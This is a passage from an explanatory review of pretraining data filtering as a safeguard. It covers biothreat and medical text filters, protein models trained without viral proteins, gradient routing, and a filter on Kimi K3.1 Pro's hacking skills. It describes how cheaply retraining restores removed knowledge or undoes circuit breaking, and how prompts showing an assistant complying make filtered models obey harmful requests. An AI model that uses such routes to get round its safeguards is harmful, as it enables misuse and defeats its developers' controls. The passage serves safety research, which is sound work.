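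Building and running both stages of the filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. About 70% of that went on preparing the classifier and its examples. The 0.83% figure should be lower for larger models, because the filter processes each document once regardless of the model's size.

The team's strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged. That was 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million out of 410 million. In a labelled test set, the blocklist flagged 98% of the documents it should have, but 56% of those it flagged were harmless.

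The blocklist's precision was probably much lower on ordinary web pages. In another version, the team used both stages and removed only documents that the classifier rated more than 50% likely to be on the subject. This version removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, so the classifier rated about eight in nine of the blocklist's removals as harmless. The blocklist included "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", and a page about childhood vaccination could easily contain two such terms.

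O'Brien's team trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from DCLM, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers and more question-and-answer examples. The team repeated a little of the filtered models' text so that every model trained for the same length of time.

### Why multiple-choice scores mislead

The forget domain is the subject researchers want to keep out of a model, and the retain domain is everything the model should still know. To measure knowledge of the forget domain, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public test of 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions. Its subjects range from the history of bioterrorism to the modified viruses that researchers use to carry genes into cells. WMDP-Bio is a proxy test. Its questions cover facts related to biological threats, and a good score doesn't show that a model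 could help anyone make a weapon.

A model can also get a good score without knowing the facts. Guessing at random gives 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. Three large language models that were given only the possible answers scored between 50% and 55%. The team removed the 405 questions that all three answered correctly this way. The team's unfiltered model scored 73% on the removed questions and 43% on the rest.

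They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the four options together. It reads the question, and the researchers calculate how probable the model finds each answer:

$$\text{score}(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(a_t\mid q,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

$q$ is the question, $a_t$ the answer's $t$-th token and $n$ its number of tokens. Each token lowers the total, so short answers would have an advantage without the division by $n$. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The model cannot compare the options, so clues such as one answer being more detailed than the others help it less. This version leaves out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers.

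A filtered model might also do badly because it has seen fewer exam questions about biology and is less used to the format. To check this, the team gave two models extra training on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents with the forbidden subject removed. Both models gained about two points and the gap between them stayed at about ten, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.

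### What the filtered models knew

The table gives accuracy in percent. The general average covers MMLU, two common-sense tests and a test of predicting a passage's last word.

| Filter | Multiple choice, easy guesses removed | Options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist only (strong) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist, then both stages for the last 50 billion tokens (weak) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
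| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when the answer options were hidden. They scored nine or ten points above chance on the multiple-choice version, perhaps because some clues remained even after the team removed the easiest questions.

*Deep Ignorance* reports no loss of unrelated abilities, and the general averages support this. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from a seven-point gain on predicting the last word of a passage. Removing biology papers is very unlikely to have caused that gain, so differences of a point or two between these models may also be due to chance. The strong filter's 1.7-point loss on MMLU could be due to chance too, or it could come from the test's biology questions.

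The filter's effect on virology knowledge is harder to judge. To look for side effects, the team used one set of MMLU questions with no biology and another on school and college biology. They excluded virology from both because it overlaps with the forget domain. That makes sense for measuring the filter's precision, but doctors, nurses and public health workers also need to know about viruses, and these two sets don't measure how much of that knowledge a filtered model loses.

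The unfiltered model also had little knowledge of biological threats for filtering to remove. With the answer options hidden, it scored only 11 points above chance. Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size but was trained on far more data, scored 21 points above chance, and today's leading models surely contain much more of this knowledge.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Their filter covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. The team calls this a reduction of 33%, because it removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

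$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 0.33$$

The drop is only 2.9 points, and the model's advantage over guessing was already small. Scores on harmless tests of prose, code, general knowledge, chemistry and biology did not fall significantly.

Chen and colleagues compared classifiers on documents written by a language model. A large model working from written instructions did slightly better than a much smaller one trained on labelled examples. But when they used the large model to check what the small one had flagged, the filter stopped working, and a model trained on the filtered data even scored slightly higher on weapons questions. They suspect that the artificial documents differed too much from real web pages. A developer who chooses a filter by its score on such documents could therefore pick the worse one, and may only find out by training a model on the filtered data.

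### Retraining on the missing subject

O'Brien's team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on papers about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They did the same to unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes text on a forbidden subject. Circuit breaking had worked about as well as filtering before the retraining, but filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining.

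Even harmless further training on Wikipedia articles quickly restored the circuit-broken models' knowledge of the forbidden subject, while the filtered models gained none. Circuit breaking leaves the facts in the model's parameters and only blocks access to them, so fairly small changes can restore it. A filtered model has to learn the facts from scratch.

Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps, so 10,000 was a large improvement. But those 10,000 steps used 305 million tokens, only about 1/1,800 of the number used in pretraining. O'Brien's team calls the models resistant up to 10,000 steps, while Maiwald and colleagues treat the same figure as an upper limit on the retraining needed to recover the lost performance.

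O'Brien's team also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the papers with either subtle errors only an expert would notice or so much misplaced school biology that the text made little sense. They added the rewritten papers to the last part of training. The false documents slowed retraining slightly on the multiple-choice test, but often raised the models' scores on the filtered subject. The team thinks the documents may have made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced contradictory errors, so the models never learned a consistent false account.

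### When the information is in the prompt

Filtering keeps facts out of a model's parameters, but the model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien's team had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers in the forget domain, then asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A filtered model can therefore help someone with the right paper if they already have it or if the model can search the web.

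Circuit breaking worked better here. Models with both safeguards answered badly even when the abstract contained the answer. The combination protected most reliably across the attacks, but it still failed when the team retrained the models and also supplied the text.

*Deep Ignorance* points out that anyone who can search for a paper can also read it without a model's help. This is a good argument where the danger lies in a single fact, but a weaker one where a beginner needs help finding a dozen papers, understanding them and working out which are wrong. The small models in this study could hardly have given that help, but current models can give much of it, so this weakness in the argument probably matters more now than it did in 2025.

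A company that keeps its model on its own servers could also use the gap by training the model without the dangerous facts and connecting it to a database of them only for approved scientists. Maiwald and colleagues mention another method, in which training confines the knowledge to a small part of the model's parameters. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep it in the version for trusted users.

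### Protein models without viral proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are about 20 common kinds, each with its own letter, so a model can learn from proteins written as strings of letters much as a language model learns from text. ESM-2, a widely used family of such models, learns by predicting hidden letters. Biologists use protein models to predict how a protein folds or what a mutation will do to it. These predictions help people design medicines and vaccines, but they could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

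Developers of released models already filter training data for this reason. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes Evo 2, a DNA model trained on 9 trillion base pairs (the units of the DNA code). Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. EvolutionaryScale removed virus data from the training set of its open protein model, ESM3-open, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins.

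Maiwald's team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well this works at different model sizes by training models with the ESM-2 design from scratch, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The widest of their four filters removed all viral proteins and any close relatives from other organisms, or 4.8% of the entries in the dataset. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11%.

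In one test, the models ranked mutations by how much they harm a protein, and the researchers compared each ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. In another test, the models predicted which parts of a protein touch when it folds, even though they are far apart in its sequence. The table shows how filtering all viral proteins out of the training data changed the scores on viral proteins. The last column is the estimated computing cost of restoring the model's ability to fill in hidden letters after the widest filter. For the two smaller models, the cost is calculated from the published amount of computation.

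| Parameters | Ranking mutations (correlation) | Finding contacts (percentage points) | Cost of restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | no significant change | −1.6 | about $1 |
| 650 million | −0.07 | −1.7 | about $14 |
| 3 billion | −0.12 | −2.8 | $47 to $79 |

Filtering lowered the correlation on viral mutations more in larger models, because the unfiltered models improved more with size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it. On non-viral proteins, both rose by about 0.23. Filtering barely changed how well the models filled in hidden letters in non-viral proteins, and the two largest filtered models became slightly better at finding contacts in them.

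The losses were uneven, however. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's measured loss in ability to fill in hidden letters. They were also the only family for which the team could be confident that the model had become worse at ranking mutations. A developer who saw only the average could think the filter had weakened the model on every kind of virus.

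Wider filtering gave diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but increased the loss on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. A developer might still choose the widest filter, since it did no measurable harm to the retain domain. Filtering is much easier with proteins than with text because protein databases record which organism each protein comes from. Web pages have no such label, so O'Brien's team had to guess what each page was about from its words.

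Maiwald's team trained each model only once and for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2. The effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped, so fully trained models might lose more. ESM-2 is also weaker on viral proteins than other protein models are, so filtering might reduce a stronger model's ability more.

### What it costs to undo a filter

Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size, using at most 1.4 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the number used in pretraining. The 3-billion-parameter model was the most expensive to retrain, at up to $79. Restoring the viral knowledge slightly reduced performance on other proteins, but by much less than it improved performance on viral ones.

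The cost of restoration rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If it kept rising in proportion to parameter count, restoring a 100-billion-parameter protein model would cost roughly $1,600 to $2,600, which would deter a casual user but not a well-funded group. Evo 2's filter doesn't seem durable either. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that modest retraining recovered much of what the exclusion had removed.

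The first public claims for the language models were bolder than the paper itself. Casper said in a University of Oxford statement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not very many and that anyone able to retrain a model for 100 steps could cheaply continue for thousands. Maiwald and colleagues later estimated that a full retraining run costs about $50, and under $100 in any case.

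That estimate covers only the rented computers. The person would also have to know how to retrain a language model and have suitable text to train it on. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they contain only fairly harmless stand-in material. O'Brien's team expects a dangerous collection to be harder to put together, because experts would have to judge which documents matter and which are wrong. As a precaution, the team did not release the documents its filter removed. The tests also measure only whether a model can answer questions about biology, and making a weapon would also take materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

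Only one person has to gather the right papers and retrain the model. They could then share it with people who know much less, as happened with the explicit versions of Stable Diffusion. Without such sharing, filtering would look like a better safeguard than the $50 cost of retraining suggests, because someone able to gather the papers may hardly need the model.

Protein models lack even this obstacle, because most of the relevant sequences are already in public databases. Maiwald's team therefore thinks that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data for retraining them. One of their results supports controlling data. When they filtered out only some viral families, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mostly on those families. A model seems to need data from a family to become good at it, so keeping new data on a dangerous family private could limit models'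 abilities on that family.

Developers can also make relearning harder during pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of a corpus and added training steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. To match a model trained on unfiltered data, the resulting 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone. Twenty times a relearning cost of $50 is still only $1,000. Needing 20 times as much text could be a bigger obstacle where suitable documents are scarce, though it would matter less if training on the same documents repeatedly worked nearly as well. The method also makes the model somewhat worse on other text, but *DETER* found that this trade-off improved as models grew.

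### Why filtering works better on facts than on behaviour

These results seem to conflict with those for toxic text. Maini and colleagues found that a model trained only on harmless pages complied with harmful requests slightly more often after fine-tuning. O'Brien's team retested two of Maini's models, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on text with toxic and harmful material filtered out.

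The team tried several ways of getting the models to comply with harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to retraining on average than the unfiltered one. A prompt containing examples of an assistant complying worked much better on the filtered model. Circuit breaking protected both models well.

O'Brien's team suggests that the difference lies in what the filter is meant to remove. Precise scientific facts appear in a small part of the training data, and a model that wasn't trained on them usually can't work them out. A propensity (a tendency to behave in a certain way) doesn't depend on such facts. For example, a model trained on no text about a small town can't name its mayor in 1923, but it can insult the mayor using words it learned from novels. Agreeing to a request is even simpler, because harmless text is full of people answering questions and following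 instructions.

This explanation is plausible but not well tested. The biology models were four times as large as Maini's, and O'Brien's team had not trained them to follow instructions. The two filters also differed in how narrowly they defined their targets. A better test would train the same model on the same corpus twice, filtering out one kind of fact in one run and one kind of behaviour in the other. Tice and colleagues' results also don't fully fit the explanation, since removing most text about AI systems made their model choose misaligned actions somewhat less often.

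If the explanation is right, a biology filter leaves a model just as likely to comply with requests as before. The model may agree to a dangerous request but get the science wrong, and it may get the science right if the prompt includes the right paper. This is another reason to combine filtering with refusal training. Developers could also make the filter more precise by removing only parts of documents, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes, but this wouldn't make the model less likely to comply.

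Judging how a mutation will affect a viral protein is a skill rather than an isolated fact or a propensity, and a model can learn some of it from other proteins. As the protein models grew, the filtered ones still improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral mutations. When Maiwald's team further trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

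## Removing medical knowledge word by word: the cost to nearby subjects

Most text filters keep or remove whole documents, although useful documents often contain unwanted passages. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They removed medicine from the training data and tried to keep biology, the most closely related subject. Their largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and lost little on biology questions. A later experiment suggests that removing tokens makes a filter stronger without making it much more selective.

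### Why whole documents are too coarse

Radford had run into this problem in 2019 while helping develop GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The team trained it on English documents, but GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray phrases and sentences in some of them. A filter that sorted pages by their main language would have kept those documents.

Medical text is scattered in the same way through FineWeb-Edu, the educational web corpus that Rathi and Radford used. Their classifier found at least one medical token in 77% of documents, but only 37% were more than a tenth medical. A separate classifier for whole documents flagged 18% of them, and only half the text in those was medical. Removing the flagged documents would therefore discard harmless text and still leave some medical text in roughly 59% of the original documents.

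### Masking and removing tokens

Pretraining normally reduces the model's total error in predicting tokens:

$$L=-\sum_t m_t\,\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th token, and $m_t$ is normally 1 for every token. In the first method, masking, Rathi and Radford set $m_t$ to 0 for medical tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict them but still uses them as context for later tokens. In the second method, removal, they also replace each medical token with a placeholder.

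In the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch", the words "inserted the catheter" might be marked as medical. A model trained with masking doesn't learn to produce those three words, but it still reads them when it predicts "before lunch", so it may learn something from them. With removal, the model sees only placeholders in their place, which leaves gaps in the text that masking avoids.

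Both methods need a label for every token. Rathi and Radford started with a published sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B. A sparse autoencoder splits a language model's internal signals into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. One Claude model described each feature, and another picked out the medical ones. The researchers then discarded features with unreliable descriptions, which left about 600.

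A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. A token next to a medical one also counted if it activated any of the features, even weakly, and this step was repeated until it added no more tokens. The method therefore marked whole phrases as well as obvious keywords.

Running Gemma over the entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It uses the text before and after each token, because a later word may show whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.894, where 1 means perfect precision and recall. The score measures agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which contain mistakes.

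### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, increasing the amount of text in step with model size. They measured each model's loss on medical papers, biology papers and papers on other subjects. To express the effect of filtering, they asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical papers. If the filtered model used $C_f$ and the unfiltered one would need only $C_b$, then:

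$$\text{compute slowdown}=\frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

At the largest size, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. Both figures grew with model size.

When data grows in proportion to parameters, computation grows with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown makes it equivalent to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters, which is smaller than any model in the series. The researchers probably had to extrapolate from the unfiltered models' results to get this figure, so it is best read as a sign of a very large slowdown rather than a precise measurement.

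Loss can also exaggerate how much a model has forgotten. A model that was never trained to output medical words gives them very low probabilities, even where it has learned some of the ideas. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) correct for this in *Beyond Data Filtering* by adjusting their models' outputs before comparing losses.

The slowdown also doesn't measure how hard it is to restore the knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi repeated the medical test with models of up to about a billion parameters. At the largest size, a token-filtered model matched an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after training on only 230,000 tokens of such papers, which is about the length of two novels, or 0.001% of the pretraining data. The document-filtered model needed 100,000 tokens.

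Token removal was still harder to undo than unlearning. Rathi and Radford compared it with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal signals on an unwanted subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much.

### What happened to medicine and biology

Both document and token filtering brought the largest models' scores close to chance on multiple-choice questions from Indian and American medical exams. Some of these scores therefore barely reflect the difference between a 30-fold and a 7,000-fold slowdown, although token filtering lowered the American exam score more than document filtering did. Token filtering slightly reduced scores on biology questions and had no visible effect on other subjects.

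The difference was clearer on open questions. Rathi and Radford gave the models common health questions and had Claude judge the answers. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer, while document filtering had a milder effect. One masked model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism. Another answer distinguished a cold from Covid by the temperature of the weather. Many of these answers were fluent, so a person who didn't know the subject might believe them.

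The researchers' main claim is that token filtering gives a better trade-off between medicine and biology. They trained models with 521 million parameters after filtering out 3% to 50% of all tokens. Whenever the two methods raised the loss on medical papers equally, token filtering raised the loss on biology papers less.

Glarou and Jaggi's figures support this only weakly. The table shows how much filtering raised the models' loss on the correct answers to test questions, compared with no filtering.

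| Parameters | Medicine, document filter | Medicine, token filter | Biology, document filter | Biology, token filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 3.04 | 0.44 | 1.01 |

Token filtering did about twice as much damage to both medicine and biology as the other filter did. With either filter, the loss on medicine rose roughly three to four times as much as the loss on biology. Unlike Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi didn't adjust the filters to do equal damage to medicine, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But a developer who switches to token filtering for stronger filtering should expect more damage to nearby subjects.

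Glarou and Jaggi's own method of training against medical text was more selective at the largest size, where it raised the loss on medicine by 4.09 and on biology by only 0.59. At the smallest size, it damaged biology more than either filter did.

### How much labelling mistakes matter

The token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels about 11% of the time. To test the effect of a worse classifier, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, though further errors mattered less once there were many. Real mistakes are less evenly spread than random ones. A classifier that missed most text about one disease would leave that knowledge in the model even if its average accuracy were high.

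A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, though this also removes harmless text. Larger models were less affected by that loss, but aggressive filtering made all the models somewhat worse.

Token classifiers filtered almost as well when the researchers trained them on coarser labels, giving every token in a sentence or document the same label. This matters for subjects where no autoencoder has suitable features. The timing of the filtering matters more, since starting 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

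### Refusing questions about a missing subject

It is better for a model to decline a question about botulism than to answer with confident nonsense. Experiments with toxic text had suggested that a model must see unwanted material before it can learn to refuse it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then giving them new questions of both kinds.

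Of the three filtering methods, only token removal helped the model learn to refuse health questions. The model trained with it refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model learned the task badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

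Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Recognising abuse is harder, because insults use words that also appear in harmless text. In a further test that fits this explanation, small token-filtered models could tell medical text from other text about as well as unfiltered models, but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

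That weakness matters when a model must refuse some questions in a field and answer others. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) kept dangerous biology in the training data and put a special marker before the most hazardous sentences. They then taught the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. The provider never supplies the marker in normal use.

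Lee and colleagues' main model, with 14 billion parameters, wrongly refused 33 of 166 ordinary virology questions. A model taught only to refuse wrongly refused 97. The researchers also varied how many of the hazardous answers in the training data were correct. Models trained on more correct answers were generally better at refusing only the hazardous questions.

These results are compatible with those of Rathi and Radford, whose ordinary questions were unrelated to medicine. They did not test whether the model could refuse a medical question and still answer a similar one about biology. Lee and colleagues' method suits only companies that keep their models on their own servers.

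### Whether to remove medicine at all

Rathi and Radford chose medicine because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, and because they could measure medical knowledge with exams. But medicine has mostly good uses, and they removed most of the models' knowledge of it with little effect on unrelated subjects. The same method would work on contraception or labour law, given suitable labels. Deciding which subjects a developer should remove, and for whom, is harder than removing them.

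The researchers' definition of "medicine" would also affect users. They based it mainly on what the exams cover, and counted virology, human physiology and the drug industry as medical, but not mental illness, pregnancy or public health. A model built using this definition could keep general advice for pregnant women but lose much of its information about the medicines they take. This gap would probably do the most harm to people who can't easily see a doctor.

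Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses. They suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a complete one, made by training the filtered model further on the missing text. They expect this further training to take fairly few resources for the developer but still many for an attacker. Glarou and Jaggi's small token counts cast doubt on whether an attacker would need that many.

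### Keeping a subject in a removable part

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduces the other way to make two versions, which is to confine a subject to a part of the model that the developer can delete. For each piece of text, training normally calculates a small change to every parameter, called the gradient. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes depending on what the text is about, so that knowledge of one subject builds up in one part of the model.

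Shilov's team uses a version with three rules:

| Text | Parts the model uses to predict it | Parts that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the sensitive subject | All | Only the removable part |
| Labelled as something else | All except the removable part | All except the removable part |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The main advantage of this method over filtering is that it still works when some labels are missing. Once the removable part specialises in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes the same part, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In one of their tests, they routed only the word "California" to one place in a model, and related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" ended up there too.

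Shilov and colleagues measured the effect with children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted its removable part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. A filter that missed the same text would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and confined biology knowledge to a small part of each layer. Deleting that part removed more biology knowledge than filtering out every biology article, and more than a stricter filter that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The model did better on those neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one, but worse than the one filtered only for biology. The method also reduced general knowledge about as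 much as cutting training compute by 5% would.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave separate removable modules to virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Switching each module on or off gives 16 versions from one training run, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each version. The results stayed close to those of filtered models at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The models also withstood retraining about as well as filtered ones, but the test used only about half a million tokens on each subject, and the researchers expect more retraining to recover some of the knowledge.

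Missing labels were still a problem. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data, their model did as well on the subjects it should have lost as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. With filtering, the model matched an ordinary one 85% of the way through. By Rathi and Radford's measure, 60% is a slowdown of roughly 1.7-fold, so Roland and colleagues' model still had much of the knowledge.

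Confining knowledge can also damage the rest of the model. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes using a similar method to isolate text the model had seen repeatedly. General performance fell even before the researchers deleted anything, and the longer the model trained, the more deletion raised its loss on other text. Shilov's version does less of this damage than Cloud's original, but nobody has shown how any version behaves in a leading commercial model.

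Anthropic worked on the modular method with the research company AE Studio, but has not used it in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

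## Kimi K3.1 Pro: leaving hacking material out of a leading coding model

Finding and exploiting flaws in software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it, so it may be impossible to separate a model's hacking ability cleanly from its other abilities. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to reduce that ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from the training data. It announced the model on October 23, 2026, as one of the strongest coding models in the world, and planned to publish its weights (parameters) by November 4.

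Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained without the filter solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, was also unfiltered but had solved only 33.3%, so the released model was far better at hacking than its predecessor despite the filter.

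### Which stages of training Moonshot filtered

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026. K3.1 Pro inherits what K3 learned in pretraining, including anything about hacking.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account of the filter. The company noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as post-training grew, although nobody had tried to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the rise to two sources. One was security material in the general data for mid-training, when developers train a pretrained model on a more selective mix of text. The other was security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training reinforces what worked. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding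 tasks.

Filtering only these later stages probably limited the effect. Rathi and Radford's token filter for medicine became about ten times less effective when they started it 40% of the way through training.

Moonshot has not disclosed K3's pretraining datasets, as NVIDIA notes on its page for the model, so outsiders don't know how much hacking material they included. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have been trained on unusually little. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few examples of such work. This is speculation based on an accusation, but if it is right, Anthropic's safeguards unintentionally limited the hacking material in K3's training data.

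### What the 9.5-point difference means

Moonshot's test uses real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, Node.js and the Exim mail server. Antipov (2026) reports in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* that the model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It must write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to run the attacker's own code, and retrieve a secret string to prove it succeeded. It has up to three attempts and no strict limit on time or text. Antipov points out that a score of 81% under these conditions does not mean the model could break into eight of any ten programs.

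Allowing three attempts makes the difference between models look smaller. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, $p$, the chance of solving a task would be:

$$P = 1-(1-p)^3$$

The table uses this formula to estimate the success rate of a single attempt. The estimates are rough because some tasks are much harder than others. The last column shows how many tasks each model would have solved if the test had 21 tasks, the smallest number that fits all four scores.

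| Model | Solved within three attempts | Estimated success per attempt | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 13% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 42% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 48% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filter | 90.5% | 54% | 19 |

By this estimate, the filter reduced the success rate of a single attempt by about a fifth. But if the test had 21 tasks, the whole difference comes from two of them, which could easily be chance. If it had 42 tasks, which would also fit the scores, the difference comes from four. Moonshot's comparison is therefore weak evidence that the filter reduced hacking ability, though it is good evidence that most of the ability remained.

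The small difference still mattered for Moonshot's release policy. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Among open models, the filter moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's rival model to below it on this test.

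### Why most of the skill remained

Suppose a program copies a user's name into a space 64 characters long without checking the name's length. To repair it, a programmer must notice the missing check, work out what a longer name would overwrite, and write a test that makes the program crash. An attacker does all of this too, then works out what to type so that the program runs the attacker's code instead of crashing. Only that last step is specific to hacking, and even that requires understanding how the program uses memory.

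A model can also learn from its mistakes while it works. It runs an exploit, finds where the program crashed, and changes the next attempt. General coding practice teaches this skill, and K3.1 Pro had much more reinforcement learning than K3. According to Antipov, Moonshot attributes the improvement in hacking partly to better programming, debugging and handling of long sequences of actions.

Independent test scores fit this explanation. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, gives results from the testing company Artificial Analysis:

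| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding tasks in a command-line terminal) | 13% | 67% |
| AutomationBench-AA (work in business software) | 58% | 73% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | 58% | 95% |
| Cyber Index (finding and fixing flaws) | 41% | 64% |

Security scores rose along with scores for ordinary work, even though Moonshot had removed security material from the new training. The filter may have missed some of that material, and Maier notes that the announcement gives no information about the training data. The model may also have kept most of the skill from K3's pretraining, before the filter was applied. Moonshot could separate these explanations by filtering K3's pretraining data as well and checking how much more ability the model lost.

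Precise facts are harder to replace in this way, as the experiments with biological threats suggested. Moonshot's test also supplies much of the specific information a model might lack, since the prompt includes the source code and the hint. O'Brien's filtered biology models likewise answered well when their prompts included the relevant abstract.

Filtering might have more effect on more specialised hacking knowledge, such as ways around the protections built into modern browsers and operating systems. K3's results in government tests suggest that a model can be good at ordinary coding but unable to complete a difficult exploit.

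### Government tests of K3 and K3.1 Pro

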